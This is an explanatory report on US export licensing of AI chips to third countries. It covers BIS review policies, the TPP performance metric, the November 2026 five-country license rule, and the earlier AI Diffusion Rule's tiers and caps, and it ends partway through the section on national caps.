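# Licensing large AI chip shipments to "untrusted" destinations, and how to define Chinese influence over countries and companies

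## AI chips, export licenses and the meaning of "untrusted"

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions mainly target China. Chinese companies have still obtained these chips, or paid for computing time on them, through third countries, especially in Southeast Asia, and US policy has shifted toward controlling sales to those countries as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the restrictions. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

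The usual proposal is to require a license for large chip shipments to "untrusted" destinations. This is milder than an embargo, which is not a serious option for Malaysia and Singapore because they are trading partners of the United States. In November 2026 BIS adopted a related requirement, a license for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Such a requirement can be a formality or close to an embargo, depending on how BIS handles the applications.

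### How an export license works

A license requirement means that a sale may go ahead only with BIS's permission. The company shipping the chips applies for the license, whether it is the chip designer, a company that builds the chips into servers, or a distributor abroad that already has them in a warehouse. The application names the chips, the quantity, the parties to the sale and the intended use. BIS shares it with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object. A 1995 executive order sets a 90-day limit for a decision, but the time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant doesn't count, so a hard case can take much longer.

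BIS can approve a license with conditions, such as a cap on the number of chips, a requirement that they stay in one building, a ban on resale, or a duty to file regular reports and screen the data center's customers. An exporter who breaks a condition breaks the law. BIS can also return an application without deciding it. It is hard to find out how often each of these happens. A commenter on the 2022 chip controls asked that any licensing data BIS might have to make public include statistics on pending, returned and conditionally approved applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied, in its October 2023 revision of the controls, that the law generally requires it to keep licensing information confidential. Outsiders therefore see few of the decisions, and claims that licensing is quick, slow, lax or strict tend to rest on leaks and on what companies choose to disclose.

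The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance the standard it will apply to license applications, which it calls the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant gets the license unless the agencies find a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, the agencies start with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must overcome a default of refusal, and many companies don't try. In January 2026, BIS moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, on the grounds that companies are more likely to apply when the default is not a refusal.

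An exporter can't learn much from the phrase "requires a license" alone, because the effect depends on how the government reviews applications. The requirement mostly gives the US government information and delays the sale under a presumption of approval, but it comes close to an embargo under a presumption of denial.

BIS can also move fast because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. It often issues an "interim final rule", putting the rule into effect first and collecting comments afterward. Companies have complained about this, and BIS answered in 2023 that delaying its first chip controls by six months would have given Chinese buyers that time to stockpile.

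### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The regulations cover three kinds of movement. An export leaves the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China. A transfer (in-country) changes the user or the use of an item within a single foreign country, as when a Malaysian company sells its servers to another company in Malaysia.

Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market, designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a chip can go from there to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains, rules of this type place a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction when it meets both a product scope, which describes the items and the listed US technology or software used to produce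 them, and a scope of destinations, uses or users.

AI chips nearly always meet the product half of the test, because American design software and factory equipment are so hard to avoid. BIS has repeatedly changed the destination half. The October 2023 rule widened it from China to a longer list of countries, and it now covers the whole world. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster counts it as a major development that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 while formally repealing most of the rule that had been the framework for worldwide licensing. Jurisdiction allows BIS to impose a license requirement but does not create one by itself, so a Taiwanese company shipping Taiwanese-made chips to a Malaysian buyer has to check whether BIS has imposed one.

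Renting computing power was long a gap in these controls. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). No chip crosses a border when a customer in Shanghai logs in to a machine in Johor. The November 2026 rule narrows this exemption for Chinese companies that rent on a large scale.

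### Measuring a chip, and a shipment

Regulators need a number for how powerful a chip is, and the one BIS uses is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI model does. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Chipmakers usually publish the doubled figure already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

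Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chipmaker from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for a mode that skips zeros in the calculation, but those don't count toward TPP. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. Lower thresholds apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

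TPP can be added up across chips, so it is a natural unit for the size of an order. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing power that a data center supplies to Chinese companies, which equals roughly 760 H100s. Nvidia's later B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so the same threshold equals about 330 of those. A fixed TPP threshold covers fewer chips with every new generation, and someone has to decide whether that is a flaw or intended.

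### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The one large relaxation in this period also depends on TPP. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips to users in China and Macau case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS's two examples are Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

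The conditions require the applicant to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The receiving facility must screen its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every batch before export.

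Two limits on the relaxation matter for Southeast Asia. It applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first, and reexports to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Sales to companies outside China that have a Chinese parent face the same presumption. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s for a data center in Shenzhen and get a neutral review, while its Malaysian subsidiary would probably be denied the same chip. There may be a reason for this, since the laboratory test and the customer list give the US government information about direct sales that it lacks once chips travel through third countries. But the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is the most dangerous destination.

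### Country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and group D holds those that concern it. The chip rules use D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Hong Kong counts as part of China under export controls, while Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules add it by name. The 2023 rule required a license for AI chips going to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, apart from a few that also appear on BIS's lists of close partners. It set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for the rest unless the buyer had a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the license requirement to all countries, but BIS never enforced the extension, and the November 2026 rule restored the older lists.

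The current lists, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, place Southeast Asia as follows.

| Country | Group D columns | AI chips need a license because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Burma (Myanmar) | D:1, D:3, D:5 | Yes |
| Vietnam | D:1, D:3 | Yes |
| Cambodia | D:1 | Yes |
| Laos | D:1 | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | None | Yes, by name, since November 2026 |
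| Brunei, Philippines, Timor-Leste | None | No |

(D:3 concerns chemical and biological weapons and plays no part in the chip rules.)

These groups are a poor guide to where AI chips are diverted, because BIS did not create them for that purpose. Under the 2023 rule, an ordinary sale to Laos needed a license, but an ordinary sale to Malaysia, a far larger data center market, did not. Countries also leave the lists for reasons unrelated to chips. Cambodia was in D:5 until the State Department lifted its arms embargo in November 2025, citing Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security" and its renewed defense cooperation with the United States. No one had to assess whether chips were safer there than before. The State Department's embargo list overrides the D:5 column, so the change took effect for exporters at once, and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations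 for Cambodia* (2026) updated the table three months later.

VietNamNet's *Đề nghị Mỹ xem xét công nhận Việt Nam* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 Vietnam's deputy prime minister, Nguyễn Văn Thắng, urged the United States to take the country off the D:1 and D:3 lists soon. The United Arab Emirates, formerly in D:4, has already left group D, and on July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was easing controls on the country.

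### Country, owner, user and size

A rule can require a license based on a list of destination countries, but also on who owns the buyer, who will use the chips, or how large the order is. Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders 2,000 H100s, about 32 million TPP.

The country is the easiest of these to check because the address is on the shipping papers, but a rule based only on country treats a hospital and a front company in Malaysia alike. A rule based on ownership would distinguish them if the seller can trace the buyer's shareholders up to an ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain. But it would miss a buyer with no Chinese shareholders who intends to rent the machines to a laboratory in Hangzhou. A rule based on users would cover that arrangement and comes closest to addressing what worries the US government, but a data center's customers change from month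 to month, and the chip seller may not know who they are a year later. Size is easy to verify, and a size threshold exempts small buyers, but it also encourages buyers to split large orders to stay below it.

In practice, rules combine these criteria. The November 2026 requirement for the five countries is based on country but excludes buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Its companion rule on rented computing power is based on the user's parent company and on size. A license requirement for large shipments to untrusted destinations would combine country and shipment size, and someone would have to decide which countries are untrusted.

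### Where "untrusted" comes from

The export regulations don't define an untrusted country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives an "unacceptable risk of diversion" as the reason for singling out the five countries, where diversion means the movement of a controlled item to a user or place without authorization. Evidence about what happens to chips could, in principle, confirm or refute that claim. "Untrusted" is broader and vaguer. It might mean that chips are diverted from a country, that its government tolerates diversion, or that Beijing has influence over that government, and a country could easily fit one of these descriptions and not the others.

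The term "untrusted" entered trade policy through the disputes over telecom equipment in 2019 and 2020, when the United States pressed other governments to keep the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G mobile networks. At a conference in Prague in May 2019, officials from some thirty countries recommended that buyers weigh the influence a foreign government might have over a supplier. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became US law in March 2020. Its section on sharing security information with telecom companies defines a "trusted" supplier as one that the Secretary of Commerce has determined is not owned by, controlled by or subject to the influence of a foreign adversary. That August the State Department expanded its Clean Network campaign, which urged governments and companies to shut out "untrusted" Chinese carriers, apps and cloud services.

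The telecom concern was about imported equipment, so the question was whether to trust the seller. Applying the same vocabulary to chip exports makes the question whether to trust the buyer and the buyer's country. The 2020 definition works fairly well for companies. It is harder to apply to countries, because a country such as Malaysia has no owner. Of the definition's three tests, only influence applies much to a sovereign state, and the law defines influence less clearly than the other two.

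### The rules in order, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS issues its first controls on advanced AI chips, with the aim of slowing China's military modernization and surveillance.
- November 17, 2023: A revised rule takes effect that extends the license requirement to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to companies anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent.
- December 2024: BIS widens its reach over foreign-made products in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) and adds 140 names to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that sellers may supply only under special license requirements.
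- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts all countries into three tiers and, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* sets out, gives exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it.
- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), under which chip factories and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips until they can show otherwise.
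- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens sales of H200-class chips to China itself to case-by-case review.
- March 13, 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws a draft for worldwide licensing graded by shipment size.
- May 31, 2026: BIS issues guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need a license too, which its spokesperson, quoted by Quartz (2026), called a clarification of requirements in place since 2023, and which the Reuters report by Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, treated as a halt to shipments.
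- November 19, 2026: A new BIS rule takes effect that formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, adds the five-country license requirement and, for the first time, requires licenses for chips in data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale.

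## Licensing by country: the five-country rule of November 2026

The most direct way to require licenses for untrusted destinations is to name the countries. The reasoning is that the US government knows roughly which countries leak chips and should review each sale to them before the chips leave. The Commerce Department drafted such a rule for two countries in 2025 but did not publish it. Sixteen months later, it adopted a rule of this kind for five countries.

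### The July 2025 draft for Malaysia and Thailand

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States planned to require a license for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. Digital Watch's summary of the report, *US targets Southeast Asia to stop AI chip leaks to China*, says officials suspected Chinese companies of getting chips such as the H100 through intermediaries in the region, including shell companies. The plan included safeguards against disrupting supply chains in Southeast Asia. Earlier that year, Malaysia's trade minister had confirmed that the United States wanted the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips in detail.

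Digital Watch also connects the plan with reports that Chinese engineers had carried data to Malaysia by hand to train AI models there, after Singapore began restricting reexports of chips. This is an awkward case for a country-based license because nobody diverted the chips from Malaysia. A license requirement could have affected the arrangement only indirectly, if BIS had refused to license chips for a data center it expected to serve such customers, or had made turning them away a condition of the license.

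The draft did not become a rule in 2025, and the department turned to the worldwide draft, which it withdrew in March 2026. Malaysia and Thailand came under a license requirement only with the November rule. Why the first draft stalled is unclear. A blogger, Justice (2026), claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would not publish a chip rule for Malaysia "over the summer", but that could mean 2025 or 2026, and Justice is the only source for this.

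### Why name countries at all

The main argument for a country list is that a rule based on the buyer's owner or the chips' eventual user works only as well as the seller's knowledge of them. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape such a rule by declining to ask. But if a seller asks and a front company deceives it with convincing papers, the seller may ship in good faith without applying for a license. The government then learns of the sale only after the chips have gone, if at all.

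A country-based requirement applies regardless of what the seller believes. If the servers are going to Johor, the seller must apply for a license, and the application shows the buyer's name, address and stated purpose to agencies that have intelligence no server maker has. The agencies may recognize a director or a warehouse that the seller wouldn't. Even when they approve the sale, they have a record of where the chips should be, so an inspector can check a year later whether they are there.

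This argument has limits, because a smuggler can also lie on a license application, and a plausible lie may get through. A list of countries also doesn't stop anyone from using a country that isn't on it. Chinese buyers who lose a route through Malaysia can try the same method in the Philippines if they have a shell company and a warehouse there. BIS seems to have expected this, since the November rule includes a quick way to add countries to the list.

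### What the requirement covers

The requirement applies to AI chips and to the computers and circuit boards that contain them. The export regulations classify the chips under 3A090 and the machines containing them under 4A090. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip belongs to the most powerful category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

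Performance density is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7 and falls into the category. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 500 square millimeters has a density of 4, which is too low. The density test exists because a buyer could otherwise get around the 4,800 threshold by wiring together many small, efficient chips that each stay under it.

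A further group of classifications, ending in ".z", takes in products that the regulations list mainly for some other reason, often encryption, but that contain a chip above the thresholds. Many servers are in this group. The requirement also extends to related software and technology, as Morrison Foerster note in their summary of the rule. BIS does not name any chipmaker, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) points out, so an AMD chip gets the same treatment as an Nvidia chip of the same performance. (Anyone who looks up the rule will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules had "artificial intelligence". BIS changed the term to follow an executive order, and the products are the same.)

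The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a country. Suppose a Malaysian company bought servers in 2025, when it needed no license, and wants to sell them to another Malaysian company in 2027. The sale is a transfer within Malaysia, so the seller needs a U.S. license even if the servers stay where they are. If the first company keeps running the servers instead, this part of the rule doesn't affect it.

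Singapore is a distribution center, so some chips only pass through it. The export regulations treat an item in transit as an export to the country where it will end up. Servers transferred between planes in Singapore on the way to Australia are therefore exports to Australia, and the Singapore requirement doesn't apply. But servers sent to a distributor's warehouse in Singapore to be held for a future buyer count as exports to Singapore.

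### No size threshold

The five-country license requirement has no minimum shipment size. The 12 million TPP threshold in the same rule applies to the separate control on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor Morrison Foerster applies it to the five countries. A supplier needs a license even to ship a Thai university a single server with eight H100s, which has about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 percent of that threshold.

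So the November rule is broader than the usual proposal to require a license for large shipments. Because the rule has no threshold, a buyer can't avoid it by splitting an order, and a smuggler who deals in dozens of chips at a time also has to apply. But the university's application will take up time that the same officials need for applications for 10,000 chips, and the university is unlikely to have an export lawyer.

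### Two descriptions of the risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion. It describes that risk as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the explanation that follows.

Calling a risk higher than normal is not quite the same as calling it unacceptable. The first claim requires a baseline, such as the share of chips that go missing in an average country, and the second requires a limit on how much diversion to accept. A country could be worse than average and still fall below that limit. A country with average diversion could also exceed it, if it bought so many chips that a small share was still a large number. BIS gives neither a baseline nor a limit, so there is no way to tell which kind of reasoning put a country on the list.

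### How BIS will review the applications

The review policy will determine how restrictive the five-country requirement is, but it is the least clear part. The Bureau of Industry and Security says at the start of the rule that it will review applications under the new remote-access control case by case, but it states no review standard alongside the five-country requirement.

The older rules give some indication of how BIS might review applications. BIS put the five countries in the section on regional stability, which also holds the license requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In 2023 that requirement came with a presumption of approval for most buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries. If BIS treats Malaysia as it treated Laos and Vietnam in 2023, a Malaysian hospital should get its license after some delay and paperwork, and the main effect will be that the US government knows about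 the sale. If BIS reviews applications case by case, a seller can't confidently promise a delivery date, and a buyer in a hurry may look elsewhere. A presumption of denial seems unlikely for countries that BIS describes only as diversion risks, but the text introducing the requirement doesn't rule it out.

Exporters may have to learn the answer from the first few licensing decisions. Because BIS keeps licensing information confidential, each company will mostly learn it from its own applications.

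### The exclusion for US companies

The five-country requirement does not apply to a buyer that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering US "ultimate consignees or end users". An ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and an end user is the party that uses them. The two differ when a US cloud company rents space in a building that a Malaysian firm owns and operates. The Malaysian firm may sign for the servers, but the American company will use them, so on this description the sale should qualify for the exclusion.

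The exclusion applies only if the party that ships or transfers the chips files reports with BIS, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). For example, a Taiwanese server maker that supplies an American company's data center in Johor would have to report each month. If it didn't, it would have shipped the chips without a license it needed.

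BIS presumably trusts US companies more because it can enforce its rules against them more easily. It can demand records from a company in Seattle, fine it, or refer its managers for prosecution without another government's help. This is a sensible reason to worry less about stolen or resold chips, but it is less relevant to who uses the chips remotely. A US cloud company that rents computing time to a customer in Shenzhen is still the chips' end user for export purposes, so the rental would not by itself disqualify the company from the exclusion. BIS relies on the remote-access control to address the customer's use of the chips.

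The exclusion also removes only the country-based license requirement. A company headquartered in California with an ultimate parent in Beijing might meet the exclusion's literal wording, but its supplier would still need a license because of the parent, under the rules on Chinese ownership that BIS has kept in place.

No other foreign or domestic companies get this treatment. Companies from Japan, Britain or the Netherlands need a license for chips going to the five countries, although their governments are close US allies with their own export control systems. The simplest explanation is that BIS wanted reports from companies it can punish directly. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia because, unlike their local and Japanese competitors, they can order servers without waiting for BIS.

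### Shipments already on the way

The rule took effect on the day it was published, but BIS included a savings clause, which lets a shipment finish its journey under the old rules. Morrison Foerster describes the clause as conditional, open to qualifying shipments en route, and limited to 30 days, or until about December 19, 2026. BIS's savings clauses normally cover goods that are already aboard a carrier, or on the dock for loading, under an actual order. A server that a Malaysian customer had paid for but that was still on a factory floor in Taiwan on November 19 would not meet such a condition.

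Some early coverage described a longer grace period. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get the new licenses. In the rule, the 90-day period is part of the remote-access control and applies to data centers that were already supplying a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies and want to continue. An exporter who relied on the longer period for a sale to Thailand could unintentionally break the law.

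### Adding countries, and the threats behind the rule

The Secretary of Commerce can extend the requirement to any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Secretary could therefore add a country without involving the State Department, which is a weak check on a decision that might upset an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives no criteria for using this power, such as a number of diverted chips or a failed inspection, and no procedure for removing a country from the list.

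The power is designed for speed. If Chinese buyers move from Malaysia to the Philippines, the Secretary can add the Philippines to the list within weeks. But companies choose data center sites years in advance, and a company that picks Manila today because the Philippines is unlisted can't be sure that will still be true when the servers arrive.

BIS also warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says the department might restrict imports from such a country, require new licenses for advanced chips, or lower the country's standing in the US export control system. Singapore, for example, could lose its place in a group called A:6, which allows exporters to send some sensitive goods there without an individual license. The department might also use the Entity List or a temporary ban on exports against foreign companies and individuals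 who take part in evasion.

Unlike the other measures, which control what the United States sells, import restrictions would affect what it buys. From Malaysia or Thailand, that includes electronics, furniture and many other goods unrelated to AI chips. A government could therefore face a trade penalty for failing to police a US rule that its own law doesn't require anyone to follow. BIS doesn't explain what tolerating evasion means. It might mean refusing to let US inspectors visit a data center or having too few customs officers, which call for very different responses.

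Being on the list also affects a country's chip designers, though this has received less attention. Chip factories and packagers must already presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips, and the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for some other purpose, and has it made in Taiwan, could find it harder to prove that the chip isn't an AI chip. BIS made the change to see more of what companies in such countries are having made abroad, a different problem from the diversion of Nvidia servers.

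BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a standing permission tied to the manufacture of AI chips. For Malaysia, where many chip companies package and test their products, this exception may partly substitute for the supply chain safeguards proposed in the 2025 draft.

### One order, four buyers in Johor

For example, a server maker in Taiwan might receive an order for 250 servers with eight H100s each, to be delivered to a data center in Johor. The order totals 2,000 chips and about 32 million TPP. The buyer could be a US cloud company, a Malaysian operator, an operator with a Japanese parent, or the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company.

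| Buyer in Johor | License before November 19, 2026? | License now? |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | No | No, if the server maker files the reports |
| Malaysian operator | No | Yes, because of the country |
| Japanese-owned operator | No | Yes, because of the country |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Yes, because of the parent | Yes, because of the parent and the country |

The US cloud company gets its servers as before. The remote-access control would apply to it if Chinese companies used more than 12 million TPP of the order, or about 95 of the 250 servers.

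The Malaysian operator needs BIS's permission for the first time, whoever its customers are. If they are all Malaysian banks, the application should be simple, and the operator mainly loses time. If the operator can't or won't name its customers, BIS has a reason to hesitate over an application that wouldn't have been required a month earlier.

The Japanese-owned operator is in the same position, and its parent's nationality helps only insofar as it reassures the officials reviewing the application. If the operator had the same 250 servers delivered to Osaka, the destination country wouldn't trigger a license requirement. Signing the contract in Tokyo wouldn't help, because BIS looks at where the chips are going.

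The rule changes very little for an openly Chinese subsidiary. The supplier already needed a license because the parent was Chinese, even though the subsidiary was in Malaysia, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. BIS probably still applies a presumption of denial.

The new rule makes more difference to a Chinese subsidiary that hides its parent. Before November, a subsidiary that convinced the server maker it was an ordinary Malaysian operator could get the servers with no application to BIS. Now the server maker has to apply in the buyer's name. Whether this stops the sale depends on whether BIS can find a parent that the server maker missed, and on how long it spends looking.

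### The missing evidence

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS does not give its evidence for choosing each country. Bureaucracy Times is a small outlet, but the objection is easy to check against the rule's explanation, which covers all five countries with a single phrase about risk. The article adds that Singapore's role in distribution, Malaysia's and Thailand's roles in electronics manufacturing, or the size of Brazil's market would not show that any of these countries tolerates illegal diversion. It also asks how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing its existing rules.

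BIS wasn't legally required to answer, and the Export Control Reform Act shields its rules from most court review. BIS may also have good reasons for silence, since a detailed account of how chips leave Malaysia would help smugglers and might expose an informant. These reasons apply less to totals. Without naming any company, BIS could publish how many inspections it attempted and completed in each country, and how many chips it couldn't find.

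The gap matters most for the less obvious choices. The reports behind the 2025 draft at least concerned Malaysia, but they described Singapore as having tightened its controls on reexports, and Singapore is now on the list too. The stated reasons don't explain why Brazil is on the list and the Philippines is not. The government may have good evidence about Brazil, but a Brazilian official who wanted to fix the problem could not learn from the rule what it is.

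The Megaspeed case may have hurried the rule along. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, of sending Nvidia chips on to China. But BIS does not mention Megaspeed as a reason for the rule, the case concerns one company in one of the five countries, and the plan for Malaysia and Thailand was already more than a year old when the rule came out.

The objection about enforcing existing rules has some force against a license requirement on its own. Selling to a hidden Chinese subsidiary was already illegal for anyone who knew about it, and more investigators might have caught more of those sales. But investigators generally arrive after the shipment, when the chips may already be on their way to China. A license requirement at least gives officials a chance to review the sale beforehand.

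### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council (the president's staff for security policy) wrote the rule and directed the work. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

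BIS may have wanted to show that the rule had support from the top of the government, or that it wasn't BIS's own idea. The press release fits either explanation. It also fits Justice's claim that Lutnick had been unwilling to publish the rule, but doesn't confirm it, since other departments might take over a rule for many reasons, including impatience. Neither the Treasury nor the National Security Council is known to have replied.

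Exporters have to obey the rule whoever drafted it. BIS issued it under Commerce's authority and a BIS docket number, and lists two of its own officials as the contacts for questions. The authorship matters more for how the rule is applied, because BIS will have to interpret it and decide on the applications. The Treasury runs financial sanctions and leads the government's reviews of foreign investment, so it knows a lot about tracing owners, but it isn't one of the departments that regularly review export license applications. The officials who chose the five countries may have had a clear idea of how strict the licensing should be, which the licensing officials may not share.

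BIS released the 132-page rule as an interim final rule, without advance notice or a public proposal that could have shown outsiders how the number of countries grew from two to five. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027. A company that wants to know why its country is on the list, or how to get it removed, has to ask BIS.

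## Licensing by tier and shipment size: the AI Diffusion Rule and the March 2026 draft

Smugglers can get around a list of five countries by shipping through any other country, and the November rule does not consider the size of an order. Some supporters of export controls would rather have the US government grade every country in advance and examine larger orders more closely. BIS wrote a rule of this kind in January 2025 but never enforced it, and the Commerce Department circulated a draft of another in early 2026 that BIS never published.

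The argument for grading every country is that smuggling can move to regions BIS hasn't restricted. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) point out that BIS put the Middle East and Central Asia under license in 2023, partly because of diversion to China, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS adds Southeast Asia, they expect the trade to move again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months after they wrote this, BIS put Brazil on its list. That fits the prediction, although BIS has not shown that smugglers went there.

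### Two reasons to count chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its first chip controls on the view that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small numbers of chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, still addressed that concern, but it was also meant to control where anyone, Chinese or not, could assemble enough chips to train the most advanced AI models.

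A size threshold is better suited to controlling who can build a very large data center than to preventing diversion. Fifty small orders from fifty hospitals don't create a very large data center, but a thousand chips that end up in Shenzhen do the same harm whether they left in one shipment or fifty. Most of the numbers in the AI Diffusion Rule come from the concern about large data centers. They are harder to use against smuggling, because a smuggler can choose the size of an order.

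### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for AI chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement by destination. This created three groups of destinations, which companies and commentators call tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 partners. Ten were in the European Union: Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A buyer in this tier needed no license if its headquarters and ultimate parent were there too, so the Tokyo subsidiary of a Malaysian company did not qualify. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

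The bottom tier was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where BIS kept its presumption of denial. The middle tier was everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, and all of Southeast Asia except Burma and Cambodia, which were under arms embargo at the time.

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the 18. Their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and their companies worked in an "ecosystem" that would encourage them to use advanced AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. An inspector could more or less check the first reason, but the second is a judgment about a country's industry and politics. BIS did not say which test each excluded country had failed.

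### The yearly allowance

A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of AI chips per calendar year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS counted chips from all suppliers toward this limit, so a buyer could not raise it by buying from a second server maker. BIS defined the buyer as the entity that owns the chips. The allowance covered only direct sales, so neither distributors nor local companies reselling their servers could use it.

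No supplier knows what its competitors have sold, so BIS relied on the buyer to certify before each sale that the order would not put the buyer over the limit. The supplier then had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days after shipping. Suppliers also had to notify BIS of shipments totaling more than 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Only BIS would have had all the certificates it took to add up a buyer's orders, and it would have received them after the chips had shipped.

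The Malaysian operator in Johor that wants 2,000 H100s, about 32 million TPP, would have been about 300 chips over the annual limit. It could have applied for a license, bought only 1,700, or bought 1,700 in December and the rest in January.

### The national caps

To buy more than the allowance, a buyer in the middle tier needed a license. BIS applied a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and after that its policy was to deny licenses. The cap was 790 million TPP (50,000 H100s) per country for 2025 through 2027 combined. Chips bought under the yearly allowance didn't count toward it.

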